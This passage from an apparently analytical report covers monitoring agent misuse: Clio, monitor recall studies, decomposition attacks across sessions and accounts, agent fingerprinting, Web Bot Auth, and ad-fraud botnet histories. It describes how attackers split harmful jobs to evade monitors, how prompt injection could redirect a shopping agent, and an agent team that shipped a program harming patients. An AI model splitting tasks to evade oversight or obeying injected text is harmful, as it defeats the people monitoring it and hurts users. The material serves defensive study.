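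Anthropic also has a system, Clio, that compares many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*). A model extracts the topic of each conversation, and software groups conversations with similar topics. A model then gives each group a title and short description, and Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

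Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them. One request for a keyword-stuffed article is unremarkable, but a large group of nearly identical requests stands out on Clio's map. The 94% figure concerns ordinary topics, not misuse, so it doesn't measure how well Clio finds such networks.

To protect privacy, Clio's models leave private details out of their summaries, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains some. Clio also discards any group that comes from only a few accounts, so it can't show an analyst a single very active abuser. A provider would have to catch that abuser through the reports on individual users. The published study left out business customers, who may run many of the agents that a provider would want to monitor.

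Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Clio processed 100,000 conversations for $48.81, so 10 million would cost about $4,900. Agent sessions would cost more because they are often much longer than conversations.

### Why another test found less benefit

An independent test of two-stage summaries was less encouraging. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 52 harmful tasks on an isolated computer, such as switching off its firewall or adding a hidden user with full privileges. Another model monitored each agent and tried to recognise that the task was malicious.

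Recall averaged 72% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor and 77% across all four monitor models tested. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitored agents running the same model, two-stage summaries raised its recall by only 3.9 percentage points, or two more tasks out of 52.

This 72% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 96% because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of summaries that were faithful to what happened. A monitor can have an accurate account of an agent copying photographs to another folder and still fail to detect that the agent is stealing them. In one of the tests by Tian and colleagues, a monitor given only the commands made this mistake. A monitor that was also given the agent's reasoning detected that the user had asked for the transfer to be stealthy.

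The tasks were also a poor fit for the method. Each was a single job of at most 15 steps, and the harm was visible within it. Two-stage summaries are meant for harm that appears only across hundreds of interactions. If a user sends 300 requests to click on ads and 4% of the summaries are wrong, 288 good summaries remain, and the click farm is still obvious. If an agent switches off a firewall once and the summary leaves that out, the monitor has no other evidence of it. Tian and colleagues showed that summaries add little when one session contains the whole offence, but they didn't test summaries on the kind of harm Anthropic built them to detect.

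Their recall figures also don't reflect false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends judging a monitor by the share of attacks it catches at a chosen false-positive rate.

### When honest agents act alike

Methods that look for similar behaviour assume that independent visitors behave differently. Metwally and colleagues could treat an overlap of 25% as suspicious because honest sites overlapped by less than 1%. Clicktok could detect reused clicks because people rarely repeat the exact gaps between their clicks. Gu and colleagues expected bots to act alike because bots are programs following the same instructions, but honest AI agents are also programs following the same instructions.

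Suppose two users each ask the same agent for running shoes under $100. Each session visits 20 websites, and 12 of them are the same. The sessions share 12 of 28 distinct websites, a similarity of 43%, even though the users don't know each other.

The effect can greatly increase a detector's false positives. In an invented example, a website compares 10 million pairs of visitors, of which 1,000 are coordinated. It flags any pair whose similarity is above 40%, which catches 90% of the coordinated pairs. It also flags 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated human visitors, but 60% of pairs of unrelated agents that run the same model on the same task.

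| Visitors | Coordinated pairs flagged | Unrelated pairs flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Agents with the same model and task | 900 | 6,000,000 | 0.015% |

Recall is the same in both rows, but the similarity has become almost worthless as evidence.

A provider can partly correct for this by holding the model and the task constant. It could run the same model on the shoe task for a thousand invented customers and measure how similar the sessions are. If unrelated sessions usually overlap by 43%, a pair at 45% is unremarkable, while a large group at 95% deserves a closer look. The provider would have to repeat this for every new model and for many kinds of task. The method would also help little with tasks where unrelated sessions are already nearly identical.

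Details that the model doesn't choose are better evidence. If 500 accounts opened within the same hour, paid with the same few cards and received instructions with the same spelling mistake, the shared model can't explain these similarities. The joining dates of the Fastclick sites were useful for the same reason. BotMiner's comparison of two groupings could work here too, if a provider grouped accounts by how they sign up and pay, and separately by what their agents do.

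A website is in a weaker position, because it may not know which model an agent runs or what the user asked for. A shop that receives 500 almost identical visits to buy a new pair of shoes can't easily tell whether they come from 500 customers or one reseller.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether activity is coordinated. If a million agents overload a small apartment listings site, its operator can limit the requests without working out whether anyone planned them.

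### Jobs split across accounts

Looking for similar behaviour also fails when the parts of a scheme look different. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful job into pieces that each seem innocent. Someone building a click-fraud program might ask one agent for code that opens web pages on a schedule, another for code that moves a mouse naturally, and a third for a way to switch between IP addresses. Each piece has honest uses, and the user combines them elsewhere.

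*Magnet* (2026) describes tests of this on nine models. The researchers made the same harmful requests in one message, over several messages, or over separate sessions. Attacks that were split across separate sessions succeeded 37.4% of the time on average. The models refused less often as the researchers spread the pieces more widely, although for some models splitting the requests made no real difference to the success rate. The researchers concluded that providers should monitor the person or organisation behind the sessions as well as each session.

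That is difficult if the person has many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed this traffic with other requests. In this arrangement, which closely resembles a botnet, a new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

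Giving a monitor more history doesn't necessarily help it find coordinated activity. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were just given more of the earlier changes missed the task, but one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for others that might serve the same hidden goal, even if they share no words, and then judging them together. In the click-fraud example, the search would have to connect a request about mouse movements with one about internet addresses. The researchers describe their method as a way to choose cases for review and say it isn't ready to be used as a complete defence. A user could get round it by using separate accounts or adding unrelated requests.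 The researchers also had no data from real services, so they couldn't say how common such attacks are.

This method requires a provider to keep people's past requests and search through them. Those requests may include medical questions, business plans and private quarrels, and nearly all of them come from users who have done nothing wrong. If the pieces are spread over several providers, they would have to pool these records or give them to an auditor like the one Metwally and colleagues imagined for advertising. Ad networks would have shared lists of internet addresses, which are much less revealing than transcripts.

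Joining records can also create false alarms. If a provider wrongly decides that three strangers are one person, their harmless requests may look like parts of a plot. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) reports that when attackers could use accounts the service had no way to connect, no defence setting the researchers tried both reliably reduced decomposition attacks and kept wrongful blocks within the limits they had set.

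A provider could intrude less on users' privacy by linking only sessions that a first monitor has marked as slightly suspicious and deleting the rest after a short time. This would miss a scheme in which every session looks entirely innocent, so the provider has to accept either some missed attacks or considerable intrusion.

### Failures between cooperating agents

Sometimes a group of agents causes harm without a dishonest user or a plan. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran the same model and worked towards the same goal. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which couldn't talk to each other.

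In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

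Single agents mostly gave more weight to the patients than teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. The average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4 when the researchers compared runs in which the agents had done the same things. The three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap,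 but this doesn't prove that they caused it, because some other difference between the runs could have affected both the testing and the final program.

The explanation worked less well for a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles. The agents had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

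Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program. All five models were versions of Claude, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

Catching these failures requires a different kind of monitoring from catching a decomposition attack. The transcripts all belong to one deployer and one job, so joining them raises few new privacy problems. But they may contain no bad action, because each programmer did what the manager asked. A monitor would have to detect an omission, for example that nobody ran the finished program on patient records before the team declared it done. The monitor could also run the program and count the sepsis cases it misses.

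## Identifying who is acting, and what identity does not prove

Counting repeat visits or linking accounts works only if the detector can identify who is acting. If Muse, Meta's personal agent, visits a shop, the shop has three ways to find out who sent it.

A website may recognise an agent from traces, such as the way it types, but these can change with the next software update. It may accept the agent's declaration, a line of text in the request giving the program's name, but anyone can copy that. Or it may verify a credential, such as a digital signature that only the agent's operator (Meta, for example) could have made. A credential is much harder to fake, but only some agents carry one.

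### Lists of bots and data centres

The ad industry's list of known bots relies on bots identifying themselves. Every browser and bot sends a "user agent" string with its requests, and a measurement company can look up the name in that string on the list. This is an easy way to catch bots that give their own names, but it misses any bot that gives the name of an ordinary browser. It also helps only if somebody acts on the result, and ad companies have shown ads to bots that identified themselves.

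Lists of data-centre addresses help identify automated traffic. Most people browse from homes, offices and phones, so a visit from a rented server is probably automated. The Media Rating Council told measurement companies to start with addresses belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest hosting companies (Ivie, Gunzerath and Pinelli, 2017, *Invalid Data-Center Traffic*). It told them to filter only addresses that consistently produced non-human traffic.

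The Council made two exceptions for legitimate users. One covers people whose traffic only passes through a data centre, for example because their employer routes all staff browsing through a rented server. The other covers people who browse on a virtual machine, a computer that runs in the data centre while they see its screen at home. Measurement companies had to keep their lists up to date, support their filters with evidence and minimise false positives. They could use their own lists, but the Council worried that different lists would produce different counts of the same traffic.

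AI agents make these lists less useful. An agent running on a rented server may be shopping for a real customer, much like the virtual-machine exception. Other cloud agents don't appear to come from a data centre. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses belonged to hosting companies, compared with 1% for the cloud agent Skyvern. Skyvern sends its traffic through residential proxies, so the traffic appears to come from ordinary homes.

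### Checking who may sell an ad space

Advertisers also need to identify sellers. A fraudster can use an ad exchange to offer space on a famous newspaper's site, then show the ad on a blank page. The operators of the Methbot botnet did this with false website names. To prevent this, the IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, a file that each publisher puts on its own site to list everyone who may sell its ad space.

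Suppose a seller offers space on the personal finance blog through an exchange, using account number 4711. The buyer opens the blog's ads.txt file and looks for a line with the exchange's name, the number 4711 and the word DIRECT or RESELLER. DIRECT means the blogger controls the account, and RESELLER means he has authorised another company to sell for him. If no line matches, the buyer should refuse the offer. A fraudster can't pass this check just by typing the blog's name, because he can't edit the file on the blogger's site.

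The buyer can then check the exchange's own file, sellers.json, which shows who gets paid through account 4711. *Before & After* (2024) explains that the same account number appears in both files, so the buyer can compare them. If the blogger's file marks the account as DIRECT but the exchange lists its owner as an intermediary, one of the files is wrong.

Each company that handles the offer on its way to the buyer is supposed to add itself to the supply-chain record sent with the offer. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes how buyers use this record and the two files to check the whole chain before deciding whether to bid.

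The files are often incomplete or wrong. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) found publishers listing account numbers that the exchange had never issued, exchanges marking sellers as confidential, and intermediaries with no sellers.json file at all. It concluded that buyers could not yet verify the chain from end to end. The 2024 study describes adoption as relatively low and enforcement as lacking. Buyers who reject every mismatch will lose honest publishers who made a typing mistake, but tolerating mismatches will let some fraud through. The number of faulty records doesn't measure how much fraud the files have prevented, because a fraudster who gave up on faking a newspaper's name would leave no faulty record.

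Even perfect ads.txt files would not stop most click fraud. If the blogger buys visits from a botnet, his own authorised account sells the ad space and every check passes. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) notes that ads.txt doesn't cover all ad fraud and that it assumes everyone involved follows the rules.

### Recognising agents by their traces

Many agents don't declare themselves, so researchers have tried to recognise them by fingerprints, combinations of traces that set one kind of visitor apart from others. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a honey website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They recorded 1,000 runs by each of seven agents and 546 by 56 students. Then they trained a classifier on most of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

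The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The classifier scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect, using only browser details such as screen size and fonts, partly because three of the agents had identical browser details on the same computer. It scored 0.999 using only behaviour, and made no mistakes using both. The students' mouse pointers moved continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted their text, and those that typed usually left less than a hundredth of a second between keys.

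The researchers also tried Cloudflare's free bot protection with its options for blocking AI bots switched on. It fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favoured FP-Agent, which the researchers had trained to recognise those same seven agents, while Cloudflare's free tool mainly blocks known bots. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

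FP-Agent's perfect score is weak evidence of how rarely it would raise false alarms on a real website. The test included only about 109 recordings of people. Even if they were independent, 109 correct results are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.7%, by the same calculation used earlier to set thresholds. Suppose 20 of a website's 10,000 visitors are agents, which is the share Packer found, and the rest are people. With a 2.7% false-positive rate, the detector would flag about 270 people along with the 20 agents, so only about 7% of the visitors it flagged would be agents.

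Two other studies combined several kinds of evidence. Fayolle and colleagues used internet addresses, the settings a program offers when it opens an encrypted connection, and browser details. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also used timing and behaviour.

| Study | Agents | People | F1, best technical layer | F1, behaviour | F1, all layers |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
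| Wang and colleagues | 7 | 56 students | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | Researchers, on two laptops | 0.93 | Not used | 0.993 |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | 30 participants | 0.79 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These scores are probably higher than the classifiers would achieve on ordinary websites. Fayolle and colleagues compared the agents with people on just two Linux laptops, so they didn't test their classifier on the range of computers that real visitors use. Kang and colleagues asked everyone to visit seven pages, but four of the six agents skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs. The classifier's input included which pages each visitor had opened, so it may have learned to recognise some agents partly by that omission, which wouldn't help identify them on another site.

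A website may need only a few features to detect AI agents. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested every combination of up to five features out of 17. Two features, the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks made without first moving the pointer there, were enough to catch every agent session with 99.4% precision. With five features, the classifier also separated people from ordinary bots, with an average F1 of 0.991. One feature alone also caught every agent, but only because the classifier labeled every visitor an agent.

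The study also shows why a website shouldn't reuse an old bot detector unchanged. One neural network trained to choose between "human" and "bot" classed 39.1% of agents as human. Adding "agent" as a third choice fixed this. However, all the agent sessions came from one model, and the ordinary bots were simulated. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while the agents were filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, so some of the difference between humans and agents may come from the tasks.

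### Whether fingerprints last

Fingerprints are less reliable when an agent does something new. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but those details would help less on computers the classifier hadn't seen.

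None of these studies trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on the next, but their results suggest that such a classifier might fail. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text and Claude for Chrome usually filled in fields without pressing any keys. Kang and colleagues tested different agents from the same two companies, and both typed one character at a time. A detector that expected OpenAI's agents to paste text would have been wrong about the one Kang and colleagues tested. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within their four-month study.

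Some agents offer a "stealth" mode meant to hide automation, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made agents easier to detect because the altered details contradicted each other. Choudhary and colleagues' classifier caught every agent even when the agents were given recorded human mouse movements. However, it was detecting the software that operated the browser, which produces fewer kinds of mouse event than a physical mouse. Better automation software could remove that difference without any improvement in the agent's underlying model. Kang and colleagues also accept that their method can't detect an agent that imitates a person perfectly.

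Agents that run on a user's own computer are harder to spot because they share the user's IP address and often the user's browser. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, two local agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they used Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could still recognise both from their browser details, so an agent that isn't blocked may still be detectable.

A classifier can even identify the model behind an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of agents running 14 models. Their classifier recognised the models with an F1 of up to 0.96, but its performance fell almost to chance when they changed the harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. Training on both harnesses raised F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier was also poor at detecting unfamiliar models,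 which is a serious weakness when companies release new ones every few weeks.

### How an agent signs its requests

Signed requests avoid this guesswork. The main method is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, proposed in May 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes the procedure. For Muse visiting a shoe shop, it would work like this:

1. Meta creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own website.
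2. Before each request, Muse's software uses the private key to sign the shop's domain name, together with the signature's creation and expiry times.
3. The request carries the signature, a list of what it covers, and a pointer to the public key.
4. The shop, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request was signed by someone who holds Meta's private key.

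The expiry time limits how long a thief could reuse a copied signature. The draft standard recommends at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. If someone steals the private key, Meta can only remove the matching public key from its website, and shops that have stored a copy will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh that copy.

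The signature must cover the shop's domain name, but it doesn't have to cover the exact page or the contents of an order. A valid signature may therefore prove that Meta's agent contacted the shop, but not that it ordered two pairs of shoes instead of one.

In August 2025, Cloudflare added a category called Signed Agents for automation that acts on users' instructions, as opposed to crawlers that work for one company. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first partners, including Goose, an open-source agent designed to run on the user's computer, and Browserbase, which supplies browsers to other companies' agents.

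By late 2026, many large companies supported signing requests, but most agent traffic probably still arrived unsigned. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as a working-group document in September. It is still a draft, as specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* notes. ChatGPT's agent and Amazon's service for running agents both sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default.

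*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around October 12 without announcing it. At the end of the month, a researcher at DataDome still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta and concluded that websites still needed fingerprinting. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't take part in signing at all.

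The split between "verified" and "suspected" agents in Google Cloud's tool reflects this partial adoption. An honest agent that declares itself but can't prove its identity is grouped with impostors as "suspected". An agent that neither declares itself nor behaves like an agent appears in neither group, so the two groups together don't count every agent.

Many websites don't block bots from their homepages. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let them all in (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells bot protection, and a site may let bots read its homepage while guarding its login page, so the figure doesn't show that two thirds of sites are defenceless.

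### From identified to trustworthy

Knowing who runs an agent doesn't make it safe for a shop to let the agent in. Suppose Muse reads a product review that contains hidden instructions, then sends the user's shoes to a stranger's address. The signature on the order is valid because Meta's software did send it. It would also be valid if the user were testing a stolen card, or if the model had misread the request and bought twelve pairs.

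*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same distinction about the web's new identity layer, which can show a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in. The ad industry has had this problem with ads.txt, since a blogger who buys visits from a botnet is still an authorised seller.

Anonymity does not show that an agent is dangerous. Someone may use an unsigned agent on a home computer to look up a shop's opening hours. Suppose a shop receives 3,000 signed sessions, of which 3 are bad, and 7,000 unsigned ones, of which 28 are bad. The unsigned sessions are four times as likely to be bad, but blocking them all would turn away 249 harmless sessions for every bad one and still let in the 3 bad signed sessions.

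Identity is more useful after something has gone wrong. The shop can complain to Meta, limit the number of requests from Muse or stop admitting it, and an impostor can't escape by claiming to be Muse. Blocking Muse because of one dishonest user would punish all its other users, so Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

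A signature from Meta also doesn't prove that the user agreed to the purchase. To prove that, the shop would need a record of who gave permission to whom, similar to the supply-chain record for ads. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to develop standards for this, and the IETF discussed delegation at its meeting in San Francisco. But even a perfect record of permission wouldn't stop an agent that someone hijacks after the user has given permission.

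In *Know Your Agent*, Tom Loosemore (2026), a consultant on digital public services, recommends limiting what an agent can do as well as checking the agent. He suggests spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo what the agent did. These measures also work when an agent uses the customer's own browser and the shop can't tell that it is dealing with software.

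### Objections to compulsory identity

If signatures are useful, websites or governments might require every agent to carry one. The main objection is privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent means for its user. People can read about an illness or a divorce lawyer without giving their names, and could lose that freedom if every agent had to identify its user.

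Supporters can reply that a signature usually identifies the company running the agent. Cloudflare proposed a registry format partly so that each customer of Amazon's agent service could sign with its own key, and noted that this "does not identify individual users". That is a good answer for a company with thousands of users, but a key that belongs to one person identifies that person once somebody has linked the two. The privacy of a user code also depends on its design. Websites that all receive the same code for a user can combine their records, which would be much harder if each site received a different code.

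Recognising unsigned agents by their behaviour isn't necessarily more private than using signatures, because a website has to record how all its visitors, including people, type and move the mouse. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 users in which behaviour removed 78% to 85% of a user's anonymity within the first minute of a session. A website that accepted signatures from agents could collect less of this data only if it stopped fingerprinting everyone else.

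Identification can also put users at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could recognise an agent's model, choose a prompt injection known to work on it, and show everyone else a normal page. A signature may make this easier, since the company's name often reveals the likely model. Hiding the name would give limited protection, because the researchers could often recognise the model without it. The better defence is to make the agent resistant to prompt injection.

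The other major objection concerns competition. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but argues that the current system lets Cloudflare both decide which agents to trust and control their access to websites. Cloudflare requires operators to register before it treats their traffic as verified, and Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites use its services. A student who builds a new agent could therefore be unable to use it on much of the web until Cloudflare approves it.

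Cloudflare replies that anybody can publish a registry in its proposed format, much as anybody can publish a list of internet addresses. The standard is also open, and Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote its June draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Others can therefore compete with Cloudflare's list, but websites don't have to use the alternatives, and most small sites will probably keep their security company's default.

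A compulsory rule would also be hard to enforce against the agents that matter most. In Wang and colleagues' test, Manus identified itself and was the only agent that Cloudflare's tool fully blocked, while the six that got through had less reason to identify themselves. If identifying an agent mainly gets it blocked, operators will have a reason to stop signing. Shopify lets signed agents make more requests, according to the security company CHEQ. A shop could also encourage signing by letting anonymous agents read its pages and asking for a signature only before they log in or pay.

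## Cases in which fraud changed faster than detection

For twenty years, ad fraudsters have reacted to detection by dropping or faking whatever gave them away. Since 2006, investigators have described large schemes that got past click limits, address checks and detection methods that assumed fake traffic never leads to a sale.

### Clickbot.A kept its numbers low

In May 2006, Swa Frantzen of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found the control page of a botnet called Clickbot.A. The page had no password and listed just over 100 hijacked computers. A month later, the security companies RSA and Panda reported that the botnet had more than 100,000.

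A simple way to catch fake clicks is to look for too many from one IP address. *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A* (Daswani and Stoppelman, 2007) describes how a botnet avoided this check. Each infected computer checked with a central server before clicking, and the server blocked further clicks once that address had made 20. The software ran inside Internet Explorer, so its requests looked like those of an ordinary browser. The operator also spread the clicks over many small search engines that showed other companies' ads for a share of the revenue, so that no single search engine received many fake clicks.

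Daswani and Stoppelman, who worked at Google, calculated the most that the botnet could have cost the company:

100,000 computers × 20 clicks × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000.

Here 0.1 is the share of clicks that led to a page with Google ads, 0.5 is the chance that the program then clicked on one, and $0.50 is the price per click. They noted that the last two numbers were too high. The total leaves out other ad networks and the fees the operator hoped to earn by sending visitors to pornographic sites.

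Google marked every click that fitted Clickbot.A's pattern as invalid, but clicks that didn't fit the pattern would not have been counted, so this doesn't show that Google caught all of the botnet's clicks. Even without detection, the botnet's limits on clicking restricted its income. Each computer clicked once every 15 minutes and reached its limit of 20 clicks in five hours, after which the operator needed another computer. The software's version numbers, such as 0.005, and its unfinished features suggest that it was a prototype.

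### DNSChanger redirected real people

The DNSChanger malware infected about four million computers between 2007 and 2011 and changed which servers they used to look up website addresses. A computer usually gets the numerical address behind a website's name from its internet provider's server. Infected computers instead got it from servers run by a mostly Estonian group, and those servers could return false addresses. According to the US indictment, someone who clicked on a search result for Apple's iTunes store could land on an unrelated site that paid for visitors. The group also replaced ads on web pages with ads that earned it money.

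A detector for automated clicking would not have flagged these clicks, because a person had made each one. Only the destination was wrong, and the operators of the site that received the visitor had no easy way to know where he had meant to go.

The security company Trend Micro had followed the group for years before the FBI and Estonian police shut it down in November 2011. US prosecutors said it had taken in at least $14 million, or about $3.50 per infected computer. Fraud Blocker, which sells click fraud protection, describes the $14 million as losses, but advertisers may have lost more than the group received because middlemen usually keep part of each payment.

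Switching off the group's servers would have left the infected computers unable to find any website, so a US court allowed a nonprofit organisation to run legitimate replacements until July 2012.

### ZeroAccess and the buyers who were real

The ZeroAccess malware, which had infected an estimated 1.9 million computers by August 2013, used both fake clicks and clicks by real people. One part of it opened web pages in a hidden browser window and clicked on ads. Another part waited for the computer's owner to click on a search result, then sent them to an advertiser with a related product. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) named this second part Serpent.

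Serpent threatened to make sales, which had seemed hard to fake, a less reliable sign of genuine clicks. Ad networks often pay less per click to publishers whose visitors rarely buy anything. Suppose a publisher sends 100 genuine visitors to a shop, and 10 of them buy something. If he adds 100 fake clicks, his rate of sales falls from 10% to 5%, and the network halves his price per click, so the fake clicks earn him nothing. But a person Serpent sends to a shop might really buy shoes, which would keep the rate up. Google had also relied on sales to defend its own filters in 2006.

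On December 5, 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed the ZeroAccess botnet's clicks. But the infected computers could also pass software directly to each other, and the operators used this network to send out new server addresses within hours. A day later, the operators stopped the fraud with an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG". They resumed it in March 2014, without redirecting people's searches. According to a news report on Vulners, Dell's security researchers saw the botnet return again in January 2015, although it had not grown.

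The seizure helped Pearce and colleagues find out who had been selling the botnet's clicks. They had records from a large ad network and expected the guilty sellers' traffic to collapse at the hour of the seizure. Many sellers did lose traffic then, but an honest seller's traffic can also collapse, for example when an advertiser's budget runs out. A statistical test that flagged many sellers on the day of the seizure also flagged many on ordinary days. The researchers therefore looked for sellers that had lost traffic suddenly and had also received many clicks from parts of the internet with infected computers. They found 54 that had depended mainly on ZeroAccess.

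From these sellers, the researchers estimated that the botnet made about a million fake clicks and cost advertisers around $100,000 a day. Both numbers are rough. The researchers had mapped only about 60% of the botnet, and they thought its total impact was probably about ten times what their partner network saw. The operators earned less than advertisers lost, because the search engine typically kept 30% of the price of a click and any resellers took a share of the rest.

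### Methbot and 3ve

Methbot ran on rented servers, though people often call it a botnet. According to a US indictment made public in 2018, its operators used more than 1,900 servers between September 2014 and December 2016. They leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered them as if they belonged to home internet providers, which got them round the lists of data-centre addresses that should have exposed them. Their software also simulated mouse movements and appeared to be logged in to Facebook.

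The software also falsely reported that its ads were appearing on more than 5,000 websites, many of them well known, which raised the price of each fake view. The industry later introduced ads.txt to make false website names easier to spot.

White Ops, now HUMAN, exposed Methbot in December 2016 and published its addresses so that other companies could block them. It estimated the number of fake views, multiplied it by a typical price, and put the scheme's income at $3 million to $5 million a day. According to the indictment, businesses paid more than $7 million over the whole period, which the scheme would have made in less than three days at White Ops's rate. Prosecutors had reason to include only what they could prove, so the true figure may lie somewhere between the two, but $3 million a day should not be treated as a measured income.

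The ad fraud operation 3ve (pronounced "Eve") ran from December 2015 to October 2018. It gave false website names and used more than 1.7 million infected computers. Many of its visits therefore came from real homes, and an ad network could not permanently block those homes' IP addresses without also blocking the people who lived there. At its peak, 3ve produced more than 3 billion bid requests a day, each inviting advertisers to bid for one ad space.

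Google and White Ops each saw part of the ad fraud operation 3ve and combined their evidence. They then brought in nearly 20 other organisations and the FBI. When the group acted in late 2018, 3ve's bid requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours. According to the indictment, businesses had paid more than $29 million for 3ve's fake views.

### BADBOX 2.0 and SlopAds

The next large schemes used cheap Android devices and phone apps. The first version of BADBOX, found in 2023, was a backdoor in uncertified devices, and HUMAN Security observed it on about 74,000 of them. The German government shut down part of it in December 2024, but the operators were already changing their methods, and BADBOX 2.0 spread to tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems. HUMAN's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* reports more than a million infected devices, while Google's *We’re taking legal action against the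 BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports over 10 million.

The operators exploited the way advertisers identify apps. They put 24 harmless apps in Google's Play Store, and infected devices ran "evil twins" of these apps that produced fake ad views. An advertiser who looked up the app would find an ordinary listing. HUMAN Security reports that the evil twins made 5 billion bid requests a week at their peak, and that the operators ran nearly 1,000 gaming websites to collect advertising money.

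The SlopAds fraud operation got past people who checked its apps by simply downloading them. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (2025) describes 224 apps that people had downloaded from the Play Store more than 38 million times. The apps fetched their fraudulent code hidden inside images. An app behaved normally if someone had found it by browsing the store, but if they had arrived through one of the operators' ads, it could run the code to open invisible web pages and click on ads there.

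SlopAds generated as many as 2.3 billion bid requests a day, but HUMAN had no estimate of what the scheme cost advertisers, according to Digiday. A HUMAN executive told The Drum (2021), in an article about an earlier scheme, that the company doesn't usually estimate such sums. The company had been less cautious with Methbot.

### The TV boxes of 2026

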